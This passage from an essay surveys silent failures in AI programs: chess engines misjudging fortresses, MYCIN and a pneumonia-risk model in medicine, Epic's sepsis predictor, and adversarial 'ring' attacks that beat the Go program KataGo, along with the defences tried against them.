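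A fortress is a position where one side has more material but can't win because the defender has sealed off every way in. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) gives a position where White can take the black queen with a knight, and all the leading programs of the time did so. But the capture lets Black build a fortress that the white queen can't get into, and White gives up a slower plan that would have won.

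Fortresses differ from the trapped bishop because no decisive event occurs just past the search limit. White can keep moving for as long as the rules allow, and the number of pieces stays the same. The program Rybka put White's lead at between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 plies. To find the draw by search alone, it might have to reach the point where the rules end the game, after each side has made 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

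Guid and Bratko proposed using the unchanging score as a warning, since the score of a won position should rise as the search deepens. They tested this on 12 known fortresses with the programs Rybka and Houdini, and the scores levelled off in all 12. Twelve positions is a small sample, and their paper also contains a case where the warning would be false. An older version of Rybka gave 4.92 to every winning position with king and rook against king once it searched four plies or more, so the scores did not guide it toward mate. Searching 10 plies, it failed to win 19 of 100 such endings within the 50 moves allowed, while a 2-ply search won all of them.

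Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who worked on Deep Blue, had suggested much the same test to a colleague there. In ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, he said that as far as he knew nobody had built it, and that programmers were lazy or uninterested in something "so unlikely to happen".

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues ran the fullest test of modern programs in *Diversifying AI* (2023). They collected 53 difficult positions, including fortresses and variations on a puzzle named after the physicist Roger Penrose, in which White is far behind in material but can draw by keeping the king on white squares. They gave each program 20 minutes a move and compared the results with those on about 500 puzzles from the website Lichess.

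| Program | Lichess puzzles solved | Fortress and Penrose positions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 99.7% | 32% |
| Stockfish 15 | 99.9% | 57% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 99.9% | 58% |

The gap is somewhat inflated, because Stockfish had been used to verify the solutions to the ordinary puzzles, and chess players had composed the hard positions to trick computers. The last column is therefore little evidence of how often a program goes wrong in normal games, but it does show that a program can score almost perfectly on one set of chess problems and much worse on another.

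Zahavy and colleagues also retrained a small version of AlphaZero. It solved under 4 per cent of the 53 positions at first, and 96 per cent after playing practice games that started from them. When the researchers held back 17 variations on positions it had practised, it solved 88 per cent of them. When they held back the original Penrose position and all its variations, it solved 2 out of 17, or 12 per cent. It had learned to handle the kinds of fortress it practised, but little of this carried over to a new kind.

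Leela Chess Zero, which also relies on a large neural network, has done better than Stockfish in some games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one in which Leela built a fortress from a lost position. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and put itself 7 points ahead, while a Leela network gave a 76 per cent chance of a draw in the same position. Stockfish's score stayed above 3, which corresponds to a winning chance of over 99 per cent, for more than 100 moves, but the game was a draw. The people who trained the network chose this example, so it doesn't show how often Leela is right about fortresses.

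The same thing happened in April 2025, when Leela gave up its queen for a fortress and drew with Stockfish after 132 moves. The Spectator printed the game and noted that human players could easily see what Stockfish had missed. It also noted that Stockfish won the match.

Stockfish 18 came out in January 2026, and its developers say that it evaluates fortresses "significantly better" than earlier versions. They credit improvements to the search, including a method that corrects the evaluation function's scores using what the search has already found. They published no fortress results, so it is hard to tell how much Stockfish has improved on version 15's 57 per cent. When they announced Stockfish 19 later the same year, they reported a further gain in playing strength but did not mention fortresses. This kind of weakness has done little harm to Stockfish's competition results. In 2026 it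 won its twelfth Top Chess Engine Championship season in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

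## Medical programs: MYCIN's rules and a learned model of pneumonia risk

Stockfish can keep winning championships while misjudging fortresses, because such a mistake usually loses it only half a point. In medicine, good average results do not make up for a death that better advice would have prevented. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics using rules written with the help of specialists. In the 1990s, another group of researchers trained programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Both did well in tests but had dangerous gaps that the tests did not reveal.

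### MYCIN's rules

MYCIN gave advice on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. It asked the doctor 50 or 60 questions about the patient, then listed the likely organisms and recommended drugs and doses. It had about 500 rules, and van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives this one as typical:

IF the organism is Gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen),
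THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Like Shannon's weights for chess, it expresses an expert's judgement, not a probability. When a rule has several conditions, MYCIN multiplies the lowest certainty among them by the rule's own factor. If the laboratory is sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.7 certain that the organism is anaerobic, the conclusion has a certainty of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

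MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, by collecting the rules that could achieve it. If a rule needed a missing fact, MYCIN tried other rules that might supply it, and prompted the doctor for it if they failed. Further rules led from the organism to a treatment. *Details of the Consultation System* prints one whose only condition is that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

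The developers wrote in *Major Lessons from This Work*, a chapter looking back on the project, that they could not prove MYCIN's conclusions correct "because the heuristics carry no guarantees". They could only measure how often experts agreed with it.

### A test against specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reported the best of these measurements. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten hard-to-diagnose meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital, including at least one bacterial, one viral, one fungal and one tuberculous case. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions for every case.

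Eight specialists from other institutions then judged whether each prescription was acceptable. They did not know who had written it, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where most raters accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
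| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The best-rated specialist scored 62.5 per cent, only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. This suggests that MYCIN was comparable to a good specialist on difficult cases of meningitis, but doesn't show that it was better, and ten cases is a small sample. MYCIN's advice failed to get majority approval in three cases. In each, it had prescribed penicillin alone, while at least half of the raters wanted two drugs.

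MYCIN also had an advantage with rare diseases. Yu and colleagues pointed out that it always retained information about a disease once somebody had entered it. A handwritten rule works the first time a doctor needs it, whereas a learned program may need many examples before it handles a rare input well. But all ten patients had a disease that MYCIN's rules covered, so the test could not show how the program would handle a disease they didn't cover.

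### The cholera patient

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, described how MYCIN handled an unfamiliar case. When told that a patient had the cholera bacterium in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that this would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. Cholera kills by draining the body of fluid through severe diarrhoea, so the urgent treatment is to replace the fluid.

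This was a silent failure, because the recommendation looked just like MYCIN's good ones. When a doctor entered a bacterium that MYCIN had no record of, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, the program displayed "unrecognized response" and rejected the name. The cholera bacterium passed this check because its name was on record, even though MYCIN's rules did not cover the illness.

MYCIN's rules could refer to bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not to illness or death. To add a rule about a patient dying before the drug worked, someone would first have had to extend what the program could represent. McCarthy added in his 1989 lecture that MYCIN did not consider processes that unfold over time. A doctor could not tell it that yesterday's patient had died and ask what to do for today's patient with the same symptoms.

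The rules also left out most of the reasons behind them. The developers explained that an expert may know that A leads to B through two intermediate steps but write only the rule from A to B. The short rule gives the right answer as long as the intermediate steps hold. A rule that goes straight from an organism to a drug depends on the unstated assumption that killing the organism will save the patient. That assumption is reasonable for many infections but fails for cholera.

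MYCIN could show a doctor which rules it had used to recommend tetracycline, but those rules could all have been sound, and the doctor would still have had to notice that a rule about fluids was missing. McCarthy found another gap by entering that a sample from a male patient was amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus. MYCIN accepted the entry.

The cholera example is somewhat unfair as a test of MYCIN, because its developers had not designed it to treat intestinal infections. McCarthy conceded that a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment, and that MYCIN did reasonably well if its users had common sense and understood its limitations. When he asked experts whether MYCIN was fit to sell to doctors, some said it would be if someone kept its information current. Others said it was not close to usable because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limitations.

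Nobody found out which group was right, because the developers never tried MYCIN on hospital wards. They stopped work on its infectious-disease rules in 1978. The reasons they gave included the cost of suitable computers, gaps in MYCIN's knowledge base and the amount of typing the program required.

### Why asthma appeared to be protective

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The programs predicted each patient's probability of death, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyses some of its data.

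Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. The researchers compared methods by AUC, the probability that a program gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one set of patients, the networks reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted features.

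Another program in the project learned explicit rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the records. Doctors knew that pneumonia was especially dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

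Developers normally test a program on held-out data, which are records kept back from training. Such a test would not have caught the problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 5 per cent of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they go to intensive care, and 25 per cent die if they stay at home.

| Stage | Care for patients with asthma | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
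| Training records | Intensive care | 5% | 5% |
| Held-out records | Intensive care | 5% | 5% |
| Use in deciding admissions | Sent home as low-risk | 5% | 25% |

The program learns the 5 per cent from the training records. The held-out patients went to similar hospitals and received similar care, so the prediction is accurate for them too. But once a hospital uses the program to decide whom to admit, it sends such patients home without the treatment that made the prediction accurate.

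The program had learned P(Y|X), the probability of death given a patient's features, under the care that hospitals were then providing. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient instead needs the probability of death if the patient goes home. The records contained few people with asthma who had been sent home, and splitting the records into two parts could not add more.

A program that correctly gave patients with asthma a high risk score would have done worse on the test, because it would have ranked many survivors in the held-out data above patients who died, lowering its AUC. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that a program earns high accuracy on the test set by predicting patterns like the one for asthma. He considers the same program good for health insurers, who want to know what happens to patients under ordinary care, but says it needs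 repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

A new patient with asthma was a dangerous input but not an unusual one, since the patient would look just like those with asthma in the training data. The unfamiliar part was the treatment, which the program's inputs did not record. Asthma served as a shortcut, a feature that predicted survival but did not cause it.

### Finding and repairing the pattern

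The project's researchers could have repaired the neural networks, for example by removing asthma from the inputs and training them again. A network might still have recovered part of the pattern from a related feature such as wheezing. The researchers decided instead not to use the networks on patients, because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home.

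The project went ahead with logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same thing about asthma, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it. No one had inspected the networks to see what they had learned about asthma. Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks must have found the pattern because a less accurate method had. This is very plausible, since logistic regression found it too, but the harm to patients was only predicted.

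For their 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues used a model that people can read but that can also follow curves and some interactions between features. It adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

risk score = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a graph showing how one feature, such as age, changes the score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the total score s into a probability. A baseline of −2.2 gives a probability of 10 per cent, close to the 10.86 per cent of patients in the data who died. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 point, which raises the probability to about 23 per cent or more.

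The researchers trained this model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. It scored 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which are harder to read, and 0.843 for logistic regression. So in this case they did not have to give up accuracy to get a model they could read.

One of its graphs showed that asthma lowered the risk. If it lowered the score by 0.3, for example, a 10 per cent probability would fall to 7.6 per cent. A researcher could delete the graph and restore the 10 per cent, but this would still be too low, because without intensive care, people with asthma are at higher risk than others. The researcher could instead raise the score by, for example, 0.5, which would make the probability about 15 per cent. The size of that increase would have to come from a doctor's judgement, since the data would not supply it.

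The model also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care. The researchers of the 1990s had not noticed either pattern. A readable model helps only if someone examines the right part of it and knows enough medicine to find it suspicious. This is easier with the pneumonia model's 56 graphs than with the more than 4,000 terms in the same paper's model for predicting hospital readmission.

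The graph for heart rate had a different problem. The records gave a heart rate of 0 for 91 per cent of patients, apparently because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If another hospital entered a normal pulse as 70, the model would still return a score, but that part of the graph would not be based on data from any patient.

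### The Epic sepsis model

The pneumonia networks were never used on patients, but hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released it in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company had built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

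Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the program independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays. The program's AUC was 0.63, far below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. According to Hospital Pharmacy Europe, the team estimated that clinicians who followed the alerts would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case of sepsis.

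Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a team member said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and was not clinically meaningful. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

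Epic released a new version in 2022 that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, give several possible reasons for the first version's poor results, including its use of antibiotics as a predictor. An order for antibiotics often means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so the program could be counted as correct for repeating the doctor's conclusion. As with asthma, the data recorded what doctors had done as well as how ill the patients were.

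The 2026 study compared both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The first version had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second did better at every site. The table gives the second version's results. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's alert level so that the program caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases they analysed.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
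|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A hospital can't safely copy another's alert level. If Michigan had used Emory's level of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. The last row also matters, because the AUCs don't measure how the program handles some of the patients who become septic soonest. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and they left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time.

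All four sites had adjusted the program to their own patients before the study began, which may account for some of the improvement. Although the study is large and recent, it tested the program on patients much like those used to adjust it, so it is only weak evidence about patients who differ from the training data. Hospitals had been slow to switch to the new version. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

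### Physicians make mistakes too

Physicians also make mistakes on rare cases. In the MYCIN test, human prescribers seven times chose a treatment that did not cover a treatable infection, including five times in the same case of tuberculous meningitis, while MYCIN never did. In the 2026 sepsis study, the new program's correct warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Rejecting a program because it fails some patients may therefore harm others it would have helped.

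An overall score is a poor way to decide whether to trust a program or a doctor with a particular patient, because the two may score equally but fail on different patients. MYCIN recognised a form of meningitis that most of the human prescribers missed, but it overlooked a danger in cholera that almost any doctor would know about. This is a reason to use a program and a doctor together, provided the doctor can recognise the program's mistakes. A doctor can easily see that tetracycline alone won't save a cholera patient, but would find it much harder to see what is wrong with a 5 per cent risk of death that a network has calculated from 46 features.

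A program can also repeat one mistake in every hospital that uses it. Doctors' mistakes are not independent either, since five of the nine human prescriptions failed in the same tuberculosis case. But the doctors in the pneumonia records were right about asthma, and their patients survived because of it. If hospitals had let the networks decide whom to admit, they would have replaced the doctors' sound judgement with a prediction that was accurate only because doctors had acted on that judgement.

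## Go programs: AlphaGo's lost game and the attack on KataGo

Go programs that learn by playing against themselves play far better than any human, but they still play badly in some unusual positions. This happens even though they can produce as many training examples as their developers can pay for, whereas the pneumonia programs could learn only from the patients in the hospitals' records. AlphaGo lost a game in 2016 after it responded badly to a single move. A few years later, researchers trained a program that loses to beginners but beats KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world, nearly every time.

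In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and an empty point next to a group is one of its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

### How a Go program chooses a move

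Google DeepMind's AlphaGo combines a search with two neural networks, a policy network and a value network. The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being the right one to play. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, so it does the job of Shannon's evaluation function. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on thousands of games between experts and then had it play thousands more against different versions of itself.

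The search builds a tree of future positions, adding one at a time. The program starts from the present position and follows promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not examined. The value network scores that position, and the policy network gives probabilities for the next moves. The program then uses the new score to update the running average of every move on the path. Programmers call each of these passes a visit. After a few hundred to a few million visits, the program normally plays the move it has visited most.

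To decide which move to follow next, programs of this kind typically use a rule like this one:

selection score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found so far after the move, P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. The table uses invented numbers, with c = 1 and N = 100, and gives a move with no visits a starting average of 0.50.

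| Move | Policy probability (P) | Visits so far (n) | Average value (Q) | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.686 |
| B | 0.295 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.690 |
| C | 0.005 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.550 |

The next visit goes to B. If the averages stay as they are, the program will not visit C until it has made about 700 visits in total. Samuel's forward pruning discarded unpromising moves for good, whereas this rule only postpones them, but the effect is the same if the program has to move before it gets to C. Even if it does get to C, the first visit returns only the value network's estimate of the resulting position. The program can therefore miss a strong move because the policy network rates it too low or because the value network misestimates the positions that follow. Enough further search can correct either error.

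### Lee Sedol's move 78

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who held 18 international titles, according to Fortune (2016). AlphaGo won the first three. In the fourth, Lee played White, and AlphaGo was in a good position for the first half of the game, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Then Lee played move 78, which the commentator Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional player, called "really brilliant".

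During the game, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, posted AlphaGo's own estimates of its chance of winning, which WGBH (2016) reported. AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, in reply to Lee. Its value network still estimated its chance of winning at around 70 per cent, and the estimate did not collapse until move 87. For eight moves, four by each player, the program chose its moves using an estimate that was much too high. It resigned after move 180. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) records that AlphaGo also won the last game, making the final score 4–1.

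A player with a 70 per cent chance of winning should still lose three times in ten, so the loss alone doesn't show that AlphaGo's estimate was wrong. Better evidence is that the estimate dropped suddenly, eight moves after the trouble had started. AlphaGo probably failed to anticipate move 78 because the policy network gave it a low probability, so the search had spent little time on it. But that can't explain the delay, because once Lee had played the move, every visit in the search started from a position that included it, and the estimate still stayed high. Either the value network misjudged the position or the policy network steered the search away from the moves that would have exposed the problem.

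After the game David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said that because the program learns from playing itself, "it's hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur". According to beSUCCESS, he added that a strong player might be able to push it into one. Lee, who was among the best players alive, managed this once in five games. We can't infer much from one loss to such a strong opponent about how many holes there were, or whether anyone could find them deliberately.

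### Training a program to find the holes

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues searched automatically for weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019 and that many professionals use to study their games. KataGo works much like AlphaGo but learned without human games. Its policy network learns to imitate the results of its own searches, and its value network learns to predict who wins when it plays itself. Without search, the version they attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits a move, it was already much stronger than any human.

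The attacking program, which the researchers called the adversary, could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It began with random weights and learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. Two features of its training made it an attack on KataGo rather than an attempt to build a better Go program. It learned only from its own moves, so it did not imitate KataGo, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It therefore looked for positions where KataGo would make a mistake, even if a competent human would not. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the adversary did not use the network's weights.

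An attacking program that began by playing at random would lose every game to KataGo and learn very slowly, so the researchers started it against an early, weaker version and moved it on to a later one whenever it was winning often enough. Once it could beat the latest version playing without search, they gradually allowed KataGo more search visits per move.

The first adversary exploited the way the game ends. It took one corner and left scattered stones in the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. A human would treat those stones as lost, but under the computer rules KataGo was set to use, the area around them doesn't count until they are captured. KataGo without search passed before capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost 247 this way. After its final move, it put its chance of winning above 99.5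 per cent every time. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points one move before losing by 86.

One could dismiss this attack as a dispute about scoring, and it stopped working once KataGo searched even a little. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and the adversary lost every game. When they trained a new adversary against this repaired version, it exposed a much more serious weakness.

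### The ring

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a closed loop of stones, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. The loop encloses a small group of the adversary's stones that looks dead. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop from outside. The diagram shows a simplified position just before the adversary captures the loop. K marks KataGo's stones, A marks the adversary's, and the plus sign is an empty point.

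```
.  A  A  A  A  A  .
A  K  K  K  K  K  A
A  K  A  A  A  K  A
A  K  A  A  +  K  A
A  K  A  A  A  K  A
A  K  K  K  K  K  A
.  A  A  A  A  A  .
```

The plus sign marks the last liberty of both KataGo's ring and the eight stones inside it. If it is the adversary's turn, it can play there and capture all 16 stones of the ring, but if it is KataGo's turn, KataGo can play there to capture the eight stones and save the ring. In real games, the ring usually still has several liberties when its fate is decided. KataGo has many chances to save it before then but tends to play elsewhere.

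In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo searched 1,600 visits per move, and its estimated chance of winning was above 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary set up its apparently dead stones on move 20 and began the encirclement on move 74. KataGo could have saved its group at any time until move 189. The researchers think a person who had played for only a few months might have found the necessary moves. KataGo did not save the group and could not recover in another 109 moves.

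AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed too high for eight moves. KataGo's typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and collapses just before the capture, often only one move before. This is a silent failure, because a person watching the estimate would think the program was winning comfortably.

The adversary used 600 visits a move throughout. These are its results against the ordinary version of KataGo, without the passing rule:

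| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by about 12 percentage points either way, but even at the low end the adversary would win most games. Searching ten million visits takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so this defense is impractical in ordinary use.

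The adversary is a weak player. The researchers put it on a public Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and reached a rank typical of beginners. One of them, a novice at Go, also beat it. KataGo beats the best professionals, and professionals would easily beat the adversary, yet the adversary beats KataGo. Rating systems are based on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C, so they would wrongly predict that KataGo beats the adversary.

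### What KataGo misjudges

Wu suspects that the network calculates whether a group is safe by passing information from stone to stone. When the stones form a ring, the information would return to where it started. Because the network can't detect this repetition, it would count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea by breaking the ring, changing as little as one stone. They chose positions where the change didn't affect which groups would live, which move was best or who was ahead. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. So the loop itself causes the mistake, not the crowded board or the adversary's strange play. The researchers also found a few places in the network's 26th layer that reacted strongly to whether the ring was complete. They warned that these might be a result of the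 fault and not its source, and nobody has shown directly that KataGo counts liberties twice.

Search can make up for the network's mistake if it goes deep enough to reach the capture. An expert on the team reviewed ten games against an earlier version of the adversary and identified the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a wrong move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but a correct one in eight of them with 500,000.

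But the adversary also learned to delay the capture so that a deeper search would miss it. When KataGo searched little, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 8.4 moves when it used ten million visits. When the researchers took five positions that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion, it still chose a losing move in all five. This is the horizon effect again, but the opponent causes it deliberately. Even a thousand times more search did not find losses only a few moves away, because Go has so many possible moves and KataGo misjudged the positions so badly.

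### People can do it too

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public server, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. He then gave it a handicap of up to nine stones and still won. A professional with a nine-stone handicap would be virtually certain to beat any opponent, human or machine. He also beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits a move.

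Players below master strength had done much the same to Samuel's program, but Wang and colleagues published the records of Pelrine's games, and others have since used the same method against several programs. Pelrine could not consult anything during play, so his games answer the objection that the adversary in the experiment had an unfair advantage because it could consult KataGo's network.

Other Go programs are also vulnerable to such attacks. The adversary itself won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, though it had never played either program before. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat those programs, and the adversary was predicting its opponent's replies with a network other than the opponent's own. Timbers and colleagues had meanwhile used a similar method against a replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that this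 attack won 90 per cent of games when the replica did not search and 65 per cent when it had 800 visits.

### Three attempts at a defence

Wu responded quickly to the first reports of the attack by selecting positions with rings by hand over several hours. From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08 per cent of its games against itself from these positions. By May 2023 the original adversary's win rate against KataGo without search had fallen from 100 per cent to 6 per cent. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved KataGo. It won 47 per cent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings, but at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

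In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence after it had been running for longer and added two of their own. Several of them had worked on the original attack. They tested each defence first against existing adversaries and then against newly trained ones.

For the second defence, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

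The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a long chain of stones passes along it step by step. If Wu's explanation is right, this could cause the weakness. The researchers therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 visits a move, the program played at about the level of the best humans.

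The table gives the adversaries' win rates, with the defending program's visits per move in brackets.

| Defence | Adversary that already existed | Newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training, KataGo of December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
| More positions added, KataGo of May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | about 3% (300) | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) |
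| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

The right-hand column shows that the programs had learned to deal with particular rings and not with rings in general. From the middle column alone, the researchers could have reported that all three defences solved the problem.

The new adversaries also took fairly little computing to train. The one that beat the KataGo of May 2024 used 9 per cent as much as KataGo, including the computing for the adversaries it was built from. The one that beat KataGo after the nine rounds used 26 per cent as much as the defender. The rounds did make KataGo harder to beat in one respect. Two other adversaries, which had not been part of the rounds, won 81 and 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only about 5 per cent when it used 4,096. KataGo also lost some ordinary playing strength, and the version from before the nine rounds beat the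 version from after them in 66 per cent of games.

The transformer result suggests that local processing is not the whole explanation. The researchers built a ring on an 11 by 11 board, in a position that Black was winning, and the transformer gave White an 80 per cent chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 2 per cent. They acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might behave differently, but they think a more likely cause is the training that all these programs share. A program that plays only against itself has an opponent with the same blind spots, so it may settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games, where the exceptions are never exploited.

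### Why the new attacks were rings again

Only one of the new adversaries found a very different attack. It got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo played as if it could then recapture a stone, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made that illegal, and a dead group of the adversary's came back to life. The attack worked in 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move. It stopped working against deeper searches because the damage comes a small, fixed number of moves after KataGo gives up the stones, and the adversary can't delay it.

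A ring gives an attacker many more options. It can be large or small, in the corner or the centre, the group inside it can have almost any shape, and the attacker can delay the capture for many moves. Tseng and colleagues say the differences between their adversaries' rings are subtle to a human. A person who has learned to defend against one can defend against all of them, usually by capturing the stones inside in time. KataGo's networks did not generalise in this way, so each variation was in effect a new problem, and there were always more variations.

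The experiments may exaggerate how dominant ring attacks are, because the researchers trained most of their adversaries from ones that already used rings. Two started from an earlier stage, before the original adversary had settled on rings. One of these found the gift of two stones, and the other went back to rings. Two cases are too few to estimate how many unrelated weaknesses KataGo has, but they show that it has at least one unrelated to rings.

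The researchers suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually close the gap. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so finding attacks with less computing would help most. Another approach is to train with a population of different opponents. They also cite another team's hybrid of the two network types, which was stronger and more resistant than a convolutional network of similar size but still evaluated some ring positions wrongly. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, so their figures may understate how well later versions resist attack.

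### Does it matter if rings almost never occur?

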